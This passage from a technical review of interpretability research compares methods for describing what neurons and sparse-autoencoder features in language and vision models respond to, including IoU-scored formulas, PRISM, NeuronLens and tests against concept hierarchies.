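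The method would probably have missed motorbikes too. If a unit's top ten sentences are all about horses, no motorbike phrase becomes a candidate. The method also assigns exactly three concepts to every unit, whether the unit responds to one or to ten.

The choice of candidates may also affect another result from Na and colleagues. In a classifier of news topics, the number of units assigned to a concept correlated at 0.73 with the concept's frequency in the training data. They conclude that the network learns to identify frequent concepts. However, a common word is also more likely to appear in a unit's ten top sentences, which gives it more chances to be selected.

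### Formulas and intersection over union

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) treats a unit as either on or off and describes it with a formula that combines a varying number of labelled concepts using AND, OR and NOT. The whole formula gets a single score, intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs where the unit fires and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

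Suppose a unit fires on 100 tokens, including 40 of the 60 tokens about horse racing and 35 of the 50 about motorbike racing, and no token is about both.

| Description | Tokens it covers | Tokens where the unit also fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse racing | 60 | 40 | 40/120 = 0.33 |
| Motorbike racing | 50 | 35 | 35/115 = 0.30 |
| Horse racing OR motorbike racing | 110 | 75 | 75/135 = 0.56 |

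If a unit responds perfectly to three equally common concepts, its IoU and average precision are both 1/3 for each concept alone and 1 for all three joined by OR.

There are far too many formulas to try all of them, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They take the ten best single concepts, extend each one with every other concept, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

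They first applied this to 512 units in an image classifier, with about 1,100 labelled concepts. They counted a unit as firing on the 0.5 per cent of image positions where it was most active. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula, which covered pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. They inspected 128 units and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated ones.

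They also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The concepts were mostly particular words or parts of speech in either sentence, and a unit counted as firing if its activation was above zero. One unit responded mainly to "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the second sentence, words that often appear in contradictions in the training data. Another responded to "nobody". When the researchers added "nobody" to the second sentence in one example, the model wrongly predicted a contradiction, as the unit's formula implied. This is some evidence that the formula describes a response the model uses. The test is weaker than an ablation, though, because the added word can affect every other unit too.

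### Extra terms can fit noise

Suppose a formula has an IoU of I/U, and a new OR term adds h tokens where the unit fires and m where it doesn't. The IoU becomes (I + h)/(U + m), which is an improvement if h/m is greater than I/U. In other words, the unit has to fire on a large enough share of the new tokens:

h/(h + m) > IoU/(1 + IoU)

The share needed is 36 per cent for the racing formula, but only 9 per cent for a formula with an IoU of 0.10. If the unit fires on 20 per cent of all inputs, even a concept unrelated to the unit will usually exceed 9 per cent. A formula that is true of every input would have an IoU of 0.20, double the original 0.10. This may partly explain why scores kept rising beyond 30 terms in the text model studied by Mu and Andreas, who included only units that fired on at least 5 per cent of the sentence pairs.

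Adding rare concepts to a good formula can fit noise. The two-term racing formula leaves 25 of the unit's 100 tokens unexplained. Suppose these are 25 different words that each occur once in the text, and the inventory includes individual words. Adding all 25 to the formula raises its IoU from 0.56 to 100/135, or 0.74. Now suppose that in a second text of the same size, the unit again fires on 75 racing tokens and 25 others, but those others are different words. If the 25 added words each occur once in this text without activating the unit, the long formula's IoU falls to 75/160, or 0.47. The two-term formula's IoU is still 0.56, so comparing the two on held-out text correctly favours the shorter one.

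A length penalty can also prevent this. Each stray word adds only 0.007 to the IoU, while adding motorbike racing to horse racing increases it by 0.22. Subtracting 0.05 per term would keep both kinds of racing and reject the stray words. But it would also reject concepts that are real but rare. For example, if greyhound racing had four tokens and all of them activated the unit, it would add only 0.03. Testing terms on held-out data could keep this concept if the second text had enough examples of it.

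Mu and Andreas limit the length of formulas instead of penalising it, and score the formulas on the same data they used to find them. They report that 42 per cent of single-concept labels in the image model were unique, compared with all of the ten-term formulas, and take this as a sign that units are specialised. But two ten-term formulas would hardly ever be identical by chance, so their uniqueness is weak evidence of specialisation.

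### When concepts don't overlap

The best formula is easy to find for mutually exclusive concepts such as languages. A token can't be both French and German, so AND and NOT are useless and the formula is a set of languages joined by OR. The inequality above implies that the best set contains exactly the languages whose activation rate is above IoU/(1 + IoU), where IoU is the best set's score. A researcher can rank the languages from highest to lowest activation rate, add them one at a time, and keep the set with the highest IoU. For K languages, this takes K calculations instead of 2^K.

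For unit B, the French–Spanish–Italian example in the first section, the best IoU is 0.55 if the languages have equal amounts of text. The cut-off is therefore 0.36, well below the three Romance rates and well above the German rate of 0.09.

Maximising IoU therefore amounts to using a threshold on activation rates that adapts to each unit. A unit with rates of 0.10 in three languages and 0.02 in three others would be assigned to the first three, while the fixed threshold of 0.30 used earlier would assign it to none. The IoU for those three languages would be only about 0.10, so a set chosen this way should always be reported with its IoU.

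### How often beam search misses the best formula

When concepts overlap, the best formula is much harder to find. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it for a given maximum length, under the usual restrictions on how a formula can combine concepts. For each partial formula, the search calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards the partial formula if that IoU is lower than one that another formula is sure to reach, and continues until no candidates remain.

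They compared the results with beam search in three image classifiers, using about 1,200 concepts that often overlap. The IoU columns in the table cover only the units for which the two searches found different formulas.

| Model | Units with a non-optimal beam-search formula | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
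| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

In most of these cases, the concepts changed. For DenseNet161, about 28 per cent of all units got a different set of concepts. Yet the gains in IoU are tiny, and many of these units were already poorly described by the researchers' standard, which treats a unit as uninterpretable if its IoU is below 0.04. So quite different sets of concepts can fit a unit almost equally well. A better search doesn't solve this, and it may even fit noise more closely.

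Sometimes the data can't distinguish between two formulas. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the unit responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms. But no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the exception only affects flowers. The optimal search found a formula that applies the exception to flowers alone and has the same IoU.

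When concepts overlapped, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly the same as plain beam search. A beam search guided by La Rosa and Gilpin's estimates took about two minutes. La Rosa and Gilpin expect the optimal search to be slower on data like Mu and Andreas's sentence pairs, where few inputs have only one concept.

### PRISM: clustering the text that activates a unit

Formulas can use only the concepts that someone has labelled. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, avoid this by having a language model write the descriptions. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

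1. It collects 1,000 text excerpts from the 1 per cent with the highest average activation for a unit.
2. It turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning and sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. It gives a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and asks for a short description of what they have in common.

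Earlier researchers had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic" (responding to one concept), but later descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then compared the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The other methods give only one description per unit.

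| Units | PRISM, best of five descriptions | PRISM, average of five | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Comparing the best of PRISM's five descriptions with another method's only description is unfair, because the best of five will usually beat a single one even if all are useless. With ten target texts, the AUROC of an irrelevant description would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five would average about 0.61. The preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* confirms this with a control that gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions belonging to other neurons. The best of five still averaged 0.65, slightly higher than the 0.64 for GPT-Explain, the best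 competing method for that model.

PRISM's 0.85 is still well above 0.65, so its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons contain real information. But individually they are about as good as GPT-Explain's. For about a third of them, the neuron's average activation was no higher on the target texts than on the random ones, so a list of five probably includes one or two concepts the neuron doesn't respond to. The average of 0.52 for Llama neurons is barely above chance.

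Responding to several concepts barely lowers a neuron's score on this test, because few of the random texts will be about its other concepts, as in Fedzechkina and colleagues' study. But the score also doesn't fall if PRISM misses a concept, so it can't show that the list of concepts is complete.

Using more clusters raised the best description's score but lowered the average. Some of that increase is expected because there are more descriptions to choose from. With five clusters, a unit that responds to eight concepts can't get a separate description for each, and a unit that responds to one concept gets five descriptions of it.

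Kopf and colleagues use the similarity between the five descriptions to measure how polysemantic a unit is. For one Gemma Scope feature, all five mentioned time, so they were very similar. Seven people rated eight units, and their ratings mostly agreed with this measure. However, descriptions can also vary because some of them are wrong.

### Assigning concepts to ranges of activation

PRISM takes its examples from the top of a unit's activation range, and its descriptions scored worse for weaker activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends the formula method to weaker activations by calculating IoU for a chosen range of activations. A unit can then have one formula for its strongest activations and another for moderate ones.

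NeuronLens, the method used for the range-restricted ablations in the previous section, instead assigns each concept a range of activations. Haider and colleagues found that nearly all the hidden-state components they tested in GPT-2 had roughly bell-shaped activation distributions, so it is reasonable to base each range on a mean and a standard deviation.

NeuronLens gives every unit a range for every concept in the inventory, whether or not the unit distinguishes between the concepts. For example, components 480 and 675 of GPT-2 were both among the top 5 per cent for all four categories in a set of news articles. Component 480 had partly separate activations for the four categories, but component 675 had almost the same activations for all of them. The four ranges for component 675 would nearly coincide, so a researcher would learn almost nothing by using them to assign an article to a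 category. The ranges are informative only if the researcher also checks how far apart they are.

Ablations by Haider and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the distributions for different concepts often matters, although the published version of their paper describes it as minimal. For two of the news categories, zeroing GPT-2's components only within the target's range reduced the model's confidence on the other categories by 1 and 7 percentage points, compared with 22 and 26 for zeroing them completely. For the remaining two categories, the range-restricted version reduced confidence more, by 31 and 51 points compared with 13 and 4.

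### Neurons compared with SAE features

Members of the same group later measured how well units separate concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the hidden-state components of Gemma-2-2B, which they call neurons, with the features of two sparse autoencoders. Their separability score is

S = √(JSD / log₂ K)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures, in bits, how much information a unit's activation gives about which of K equally common concepts the input belongs to. Identifying the concept with certainty takes log₂ K bits, so S² is the share of that information the activation provides. The table shows the average score over all units in a layer.

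| Units | Four parts of speech | Four news categories | Fourteen encyclopedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state components | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

A hidden-state component with a score of 0.37 provides about 13 per cent of the information needed to identify the news category, and an SAE feature with a score of 0.71 provides about half. The hidden-state figure is hard to reconcile with the minimal overlap that Haider and colleagues reported, but they were describing the components that respond most strongly to a concept, and these averages include all components.

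The SAE scores may be too high. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, so a feature that fires on just one text counts as perfectly separable. Larger autoencoders probably have more of these rare features, which could explain some of the increase in scores between the 16,000-feature and 65,000-feature autoencoders. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of the increase they explain.

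They also listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how many were on every list. For the four parts of speech, this overlap fell from about 38 per cent for hidden-state components to about 18 per cent for the smaller SAE, so fewer top units respond to all four categories. The overlap excludes features that respond to only some of the categories, such as nouns and verbs, so the number of those features could have risen while the overlap fell.

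Their ablations suggest that SAE features still combine concepts. One method reduces an activation according to the probability that it came from the target concept. For example, it halves an activation that is equally typical of two concepts and never occurs for any others. This method removed the target concept more selectively when applied to SAE features than to hidden-state components in 38 of 40 comparisons. Zeroing whole units was more selective with SAE features in only 19 of 40. If most SAE features responded to a single concept, we would expect zeroing them to have a clearer advantage over zeroing hidden-state components.

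Kopf and colleagues' descriptions were less accurate for SAE features than for neurons, which seems to contradict Fereidouni and colleagues' finding that SAE features are less mixed. But the descriptions of Gemma Scope features were the most similar to one another, which fits that finding. A feature can respond to a narrow range of text and still be hard to describe well enough for a language model to write new text that activates it.

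### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | Source of the concepts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised input | The model's vocabulary | Concepts that don't appear in the one input it produces |
| Repeated phrases | The unit's ten top sentences | Concepts absent from those sentences, and any beyond the third |
| Formulas scored by IoU | A labelled inventory | Concepts nobody has labelled |
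| PRISM | Descriptions written by a language model | Concepts outside the top 1 per cent of excerpts |
| NeuronLens | A labelled inventory | Whether the unit distinguishes the concepts at all |

Using more excerpts does not necessarily reveal a unit's weaker concepts. Suppose 2 per cent of a corpus is about horse racing and 1 per cent is about motorbike racing, and a unit always has a higher average activation on the horse-racing excerpts. PRISM's top 1 per cent then contains only horse-racing excerpts, and all five of its clusters will be about horse racing. Mu and Andreas's image threshold, the top 0.5 per cent of positions, could exclude a weaker concept in the same way. Their threshold for the text model, any activation above zero, would include both kinds of racing.

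A labelled inventory avoids that problem but can obscure what the concepts have in common. Mu and Andreas's method gave one image unit the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They noticed that all three have vertical rails, which the dataset did not label. Of the 88 units they judged meaningful, 28 responded to a visual property like this that was not obvious from the formula's words. A language model that reads or sees the examples might name such a property directly, as PRISM did with time.

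A researcher could combine the two approaches by having a language model propose concepts from examples across a unit's whole range of activation, then collecting new examples of each concept and measuring the unit's response to them. Some of the proposed concepts would be wrong, but unlike PRISM's five descriptions, the resulting profile would show which ones. The profile would still depend on the corpus that supplied the first examples, because the model can't propose a concept that never appears there.

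## Sparse autoencoder features tested against known hierarchies

A researcher who has worked out which concepts a unit responds to usually has no independent way to check the set. Hierarchies of concepts help because they supply sets that people have already agreed on. For example, a hierarchy may list apples, cheese and other foods under "food". If a model has a feature for food, the feature should respond to every food on the list and to nothing else. Bondielli and colleagues had no such list for the features they found on two or more parts of speech.

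The agreed set is the right answer only if the feature exists. In a simulation with planted units, the experimenter knows what each unit responds to, but nobody knows whether a given language model has a food feature. A failed search may therefore mean either that the method missed the feature or that the model doesn't have one.

### Splitting and absorption

The broader category in a hierarchy is the parent, and the narrower ones are its children. A parent feature responds to the whole category, and a child feature responds to one part of it.

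In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger autoencoder replace one broad feature in a smaller autoencoder. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a broad San Francisco feature in one of their smaller autoencoders, and separate features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two places in the city, in a larger one.

In absorption, the parent feature remains but stops firing on some of its children. A food feature might fire on every food except potatoes, which have their own feature. Training encourages this because it limits how many features can be active at once. If the potato feature's direction already includes the general food direction, the autoencoder can represent potatoes with one active feature instead of two.

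If an inventory lists foods individually, a food feature with absorbed children is a subset-responsive unit, and the usual scores can easily miss it. Suppose a category has ten equally common children, and a feature fires on every input from m of them and on nothing else. Its F1 is 2m/(m + 10) for the whole category and 2/(m + 1) for any one of the m children.

| Children the feature responds to | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
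|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the parent category | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| F1 for one of its children | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

A feature that responds to three of the ten children scores about 0.5 at both levels, so a search for either parents or children will probably miss it. A feature that misses one child completely scores 0.95 for the parent, which few researchers would question. A feature that fires on 90 per cent of the inputs from every child gets the same score. Measuring recall separately for each child would distinguish the two cases. Testing a single parent–child pair would not be enough, because it can show that a food feature covers potatoes but not whether it covers cheese.

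### Prefixes, cities and species

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report the broadest test against labelled hierarchies. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector and don't generate text, so the results may not carry over to models that do.

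| Hierarchy | Inputs | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word prefixes | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Cities | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Species | Names of 123,495 species | 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families, 43 genera |

For each category, they used half of the data to choose the single feature and activation threshold with the highest F1, then calculated F1 on the other half. A parent category's score pools all its children, so it doesn't show how well the feature detects each one.

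Average F1 generally rose with the size of the autoencoder at every level of the three hierarchies, and was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features. This is good evidence that larger autoencoders don't simply replace broad features with narrow ones. The result for cities depended on the wording of the inputs. The researchers put each city's name into a question about its continent or country, because no autoencoder reliably detected the continent without such a question. So a feature may seem to miss part of a category only because the test inputs don't make the category prominent.

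### A prefix feature that shrinks and recovers

Some features did stop responding to some of their child concepts, which the average doesn't show. In the Gemini autoencoders, F1 for words beginning with "a" fell and then rose again as autoencoder size increased. The table shows, for each of four two-letter prefixes, the share of words with that prefix that activated the best "a" feature.

| Features in the autoencoder | ah | ab | ap | as |
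|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the autoencoder with 2,048 features, three other features responded to most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words in place of the "a" feature. A researcher who studied only this autoencoder and used a threshold of 0.30 would conclude that the "a" feature responds to "ah", "ap" and "as". With a threshold of 0.50, the researcher would conclude that it responds only to "ah".

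Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of features an autoencoder has for a family of concepts. Suppose a model represents a dog as "pet" plus "dog", and a cat as "pet" plus "cat". An autoencoder with one feature for pets learns a direction close to "pet", and this feature fires on both animals. With two features, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

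They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough autoencoder recovers the parent and the children of every sufficiently common family. For families of one parent and two children, the condition is

p ≥ C · T(m/3)

where p is how often the family occurs, m is the number of features, T(n) is the combined frequency of all families after the n most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T shrinks and rarer families meet the condition. The proof assumes that the autoencoder uses the right number of active features per input, which nobody knows for a real model.

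That assumption matters because describing a dog takes one active feature if "pet plus dog" is a single direction, but two if "pet" and "dog" are separate. These Top-K autoencoders keep only the k strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero. The researchers used k = 32 in the autoencoders with up to 4,096 features and k = 128 in the two largest. When they raised k to 128 in the smaller ones too, the dip for "a" disappeared. The dip may therefore be due more to the low limit on active features than to the size of the autoencoder.

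### Searching more than one autoencoder

A search that uses a single autoencoder can find a set of concepts that is an artifact of its settings. One Gemini feature in the 4,096-feature autoencoder fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers toy franchise, including one question that didn't contain the word "transform". In the largest autoencoder, the franchise and the electrical devices had separate features. The same method would find a subset-responsive feature at one size and single-concept features at another, even with the same model.

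Comparing several sizes is a sensible precaution, but it requires recognising the same feature in each. Peng and colleagues mostly compared features by direction. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match in every larger one. But two features can have nearly the same direction and respond to different sets of inputs. The 2,048-feature autoencoder's "a" feature pointed almost exactly the same way as the one in the largest autoencoder, yet missed most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Peng and colleagues also compared activations on the same inputs, which is safer. By that measure, 60 per cent of the Gemini features and 66 per cent of the Nemotron features had a match at every larger size.

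Retraining an autoencoder with a different random seed also changes its features. Two Gemini autoencoders with 4,096 features shared 87 per cent of their directions, but two with 32,768 shared only 55 per cent. An unusual set of concepts found in one large autoencoder may well be missing from another trained with a different seed.

### Ordering units by the tokens that activate them

F1 tests begin with a category and look for the feature that fits it best. The lattice mentioned earlier, from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, starts with the units instead. It comes from a mathematical method called formal concept analysis. Suppose unit 1 fires on "apple", "plum", "cheese" and "ham", and unit 2 fires on "apple", "plum", "oak" and "rose". The method has two operations:

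- f(C) is the set of units that fire on every token in C.
- g(M) is the set of tokens on which every unit in M fires.

Applying f and then g gives g(f(C)), the smallest set containing C that these units can pick out together. For C = {apple, plum}, both units respond to both tokens, and the only tokens they share are "apple" and "plum". The two units together identify fruit, although neither responds only to fruit. For C = {apple, cheese}, only unit 1 responds to both tokens, so the result is all four foods. These units therefore can't separate "apple" and "cheese" from the other foods.

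The method then puts unit A below unit B if every token that activates A also activates B. A unit can have several parents in the resulting lattice, unlike in a tree.

Real units fire too unreliably for the exact version of this method. If ten units each fire independently on 90 per cent of a concept's tokens, all ten fire together on only 35 per cent of them. The researchers therefore usually represent a concept by a single unit. Among the units that fire on at least 70 per cent of the concept's tokens, they choose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall.

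### Overlapping concepts in two dimensions

The researchers first tested groups of units on synthetic data in which each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. In an ordinary autoencoder that uses ReLU, a feature fires on one side of a straight line. One line can separate an outer cluster from the others, but it takes several lines to enclose a cluster in the middle.

This idea also gives exact conditions for when ReLU features can separate a concept from everything else. Let Conv(C) be the smallest convex shape containing the concept's points, and let D be all the other points, plus any points they approach arbitrarily closely. A group of ReLU features can separate the concept if and only if Conv(C) and D share no points. A single feature can do so only if Conv(C) also shares no points with the smallest closed convex shape containing D, which is a much stronger requirement.

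The table shows F1 for two concepts in a dataset of 12 partly overlapping clusters. A group "fires" when all its members do.

| Concept | Autoencoder | Best single unit | Best group | Units in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps one other concept | ReLU | 0.71 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Overlaps one other concept | Top-K | 0.78 | 0.91 | 5 |
| Overlaps three other concepts | ReLU | 0.28 | 0.63 | 5 |

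These are the best results from ten training runs, and they varied considerably between runs. As with the earlier probe for French, units that each respond to several concepts can together detect one of them accurately. On real data, the benefit of combining units depended on the type of autoencoder. A single Top-K unit gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15 concepts tested (ten image classes and five star ratings for reviews). A Top-K unit can be more selective on its own because competition from other units adds boundaries to the region where it fires.

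The synthetic data also produced a false hierarchy. None of the clusters was a parent of any other, yet the units that covered a cluster near the centre typically also covered 92 to 95 per cent of its neighbour further out, while the units that covered the outer cluster typically covered 70 to 73 per cent of the inner one. A researcher who saw only the activations could easily mistake the two clusters for a parent and a child.

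Such overlaps also led to wrong labels. Some concepts' units also covered the whole of another concept. When the researchers chose the best group for one of these concepts and labelled that group with its highest-scoring concept, the label was wrong at least 80 per cent of the time. The label was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time for concepts that lay inside another concept's region and contained no other concept.

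### First letters in Gemma

To test a real language model, the same paper used 36 autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The inputs were 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary. The parent concepts were the 26 possible first letters, and the children were two-letter prefixes such as "st".

The parent unit for each letter is the one whose input weights best match those of a linear probe for that letter. The table shows averages for four Top-K autoencoders. A unit "covers" a prefix or letter if it fires on at least half of that prefix's or letter's tokens.

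| Features | Active features per token | Share of the letter's prefixes covered | Precision for the letter | Number of letters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 40 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 65k | 40 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| 65k | 160 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 65k | 640 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 8.9 |

The prefix column comes closest of all the tests in these studies to checking a parent's full set of children, because it includes every prefix with at least 20 tokens. With 40 active features, the larger autoencoder's parent units lost more than a third of their children. Allowing 160 active features restored them, which agrees with what Peng and colleagues found in embedding models. With 640, the parent units became too broad. The unit for one letter covered almost nine letters, so it again responded to a subset, this time of the alphabet rather than of one letter's prefixes.

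Counting children can still overstate how well a unit covers its concept. The 65k units with 40 active features had an F1 of only 0.39 despite their high precision, so they fired on about a quarter of their letter's tokens. If they covered 62 per cent of the prefixes, the ones they missed were probably the most common, which are also the most likely to have their own features.

### Reading the gaps in a parent's coverage

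One parent unit for "s" did not fire on 682 of the test tokens beginning with that letter. A different unit fired instead on 306 of them, including "stasis" and "stal". This second unit fired on "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "isStatic", and only 56 per cent of its tokens began with "s", so it is not a child feature for words that begin with "st". Describing the parent as responding to "s" except before "t" would therefore leave out the reason for the gap, which is that the two units' concepts overlap and the second unit can fire in place of the parent on tokens that fit both.

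*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* concludes more generally that absorption is an overlap between concepts rather than a child concept contained in its parent. Of the 7,067 units that took over a parent's tokens, none lay below the parent unit in the lattice. This is weak evidence, because a unit lies below another only if at least 70 per cent of its tokens activate the other, and in absorption the parent fails to fire on some of the child's tokens. Even a perfect child feature would fail this test if the parent missed more than 30 per cent of its tokens. Better evidence is that about half of these units' tokens began with letters other than the parent's.

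In Top-K autoencoders, researchers can partly check for absorption by reading each unit's score before the autoencoder discards all but the k highest. With k = 20, the parent's score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens where only a child unit fired, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random unit. So the information about the parent was usually present, but other units scored higher. A response profile based on these scores would show whether the parent favours the missing children at all. But the scores were often far below the cut-off, and with k = 80 or more, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

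Most units didn't match the human categories even without absorption. Only 5 per cent of the letters had a unit that fired on at least 70 per cent of their tokens with a precision of at least 0.70. More often, the best unit fired on all of a letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The unit for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers suggest that such units respond to a letter near the start of a token. A list of first letters doesn't include that concept, so the extra tokens count as errors.

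The autoencoders reproduced the hierarchy even less often. The researchers compared 58,104 pairs in which one human concept contains another, such as "s" and "st", counting each pair once per autoencoder. In only 0.8 per cent of cases did the child's unit fire on a proper subset of the tokens that the parent's unit fired on. In 39 per cent, the same unit represented both concepts, and in 29 per cent neither unit's tokens contained the other's. Most of the rest had no usable parent unit. For example, "tw" was matched to the unit for "w" rather than the one for "t", because the "w" unit also fires on tokens with "w" as the second letter.

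The same happened with meanings. In 60 per cent of cases, the unit for a list of words, such as weekdays, lay outside the unit for its group, such as "time". This occurred for only 13 per cent of random subsets of the same size, so the lists' small size doesn't fully explain it. Because these comparisons test one pair at a time, they can't show how many of a group's lists any single unit covers.

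### Intersections can have a meaning, but differences usually don't

In the example with food and plants, the tokens shared by the two units had a clear meaning. To see how often this happens in Gemma, the researchers took 120 pairs of units that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, a language model wrote a rule describing some of the shared tokens and applied it to new tokens. The rule had an F1 above 0.70 for 37 pairs (31 per cent).

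Sometimes the shared meaning was obvious from the units. One unit fired on names from the ancient world, such as "Hadrian" and "Pompeii", and another on words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Together they picked out words about ancient times. Other cases were less obvious. One unit fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting and arranging, and both fired on words such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". The rule for these shared tokens had an F1 of 0.94.

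A language model judged that seven of the 37 intersections had a meaning that neither unit showed alone. That number is uncertain, because the model's judgements about whether an intersection captured what two units share didn't predict how well the rule worked on new tokens. The scores on new tokens are more reliable, and they show that units that often fire together don't necessarily share a meaning. Six pairs had no describable pattern, including one that fired together 18 times as often as chance.

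Differences between units were much less meaningful. A rule had an F1 above 0.70 for only 1 to 4 per cent of the sets of tokens on which one unit fired and the other didn't. The rules even accepted tokens from the intersection more often (34 to 41 per cent) than tokens from the difference they were meant to describe (27 per cent). In the example above, removing the plant unit's tokens from the food unit's leaves "cheese" and "ham", which are both animal products. In a real model, the remainder is more likely to be a mixture of less typical tokens, so a description of a unit as responding to one concept "but not" another should be tested on new text.

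### Parent–child pairs from co-activation

Without a labelled hierarchy, researchers often look for pairs of features in which one nearly always fires with the other. The usual measure is activation coverage:

coverage = (tokens on which both features fire) / (tokens on which the child fires)

Peng and colleagues used feature correlations to extract 114,762 parent–child pairs from their largest Gemini autoencoder. One chain ran from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". They didn't test the food feature against a list of foods, so we don't know whether it has gaps like those in the "a" feature.

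High coverage can also pair unrelated features. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", had perfect coverage of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only weakly active on these political words, so a threshold above zero might have removed the pair. In the second, a feature with no clear meaning fired on 20 per cent of all tokens and had perfect coverage of many narrower features.

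The Gemma experiments suggest that broad parents are a common source of error. The researchers wrote a rule for each unit in a pair and tested whether the child was a kind of its parent. Seventy per cent of pairs passed when the parent fired on less than 1 per cent of tokens, but only 3 per cent passed when it fired on more than 10 per cent. Of the child units, 87 per cent had a parent that broad. Each figure comes from only about 40 pairs, but the difference is large.

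To exclude unrelated pairs, Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child feature fires and treat the probe's weights, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. If d_c and d_p are the output directions of the child and parent, the pair's score is

S = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

The score is high only if both features help reconstruct the child's concept. It was low for the political feature and higher for two features that were actually about time.

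Cao and colleagues' autoencoder, Tree SAE, builds a hierarchy into its features during training. It assigns each child feature to a parent and sets the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive. It also trains the parents to reconstruct the activations without their children, which pushes each parent towards what its children have in common. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAE learns more coherent parent–child pairs than earlier autoencoders.

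Tree SAEs prevent an assigned child from firing unless its parent fires, so coverage can't count as evidence for these assigned pairs. Both of the unrelated pairs above come from Tree SAEs, so this rule may explain their perfect coverage, although Cao and colleagues report similar errors in other autoencoders. Even with the rule, a food feature could fail to fire on cheese if cheese has no feature of its own or if the cheese feature belongs to a different parent. The conditions apply to one pair at a time, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that a parent covers its whole category.

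### Hierarchies in vision models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, a study of vision models, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) went beyond pairs. They set out requirements for a good hierarchy and measured how well several kinds of autoencoder trained on visual data met them, rather than comparing the features with a known taxonomy.

Some of their measures apply to pairs, such as how often the parent is active when the child is. Others use all the children assigned to a parent. One of these, refinement frequency, is the share of the parent's active inputs on which at least one child is also active. If a "tennis" feature has children for rackets and serves, most images that activate it should also activate at least one of them. If the racket feature is active on all of those images, the score is 1 even if the other child has nothing to do with tennis.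 The score also can't reveal a child that the hierarchy leaves out.

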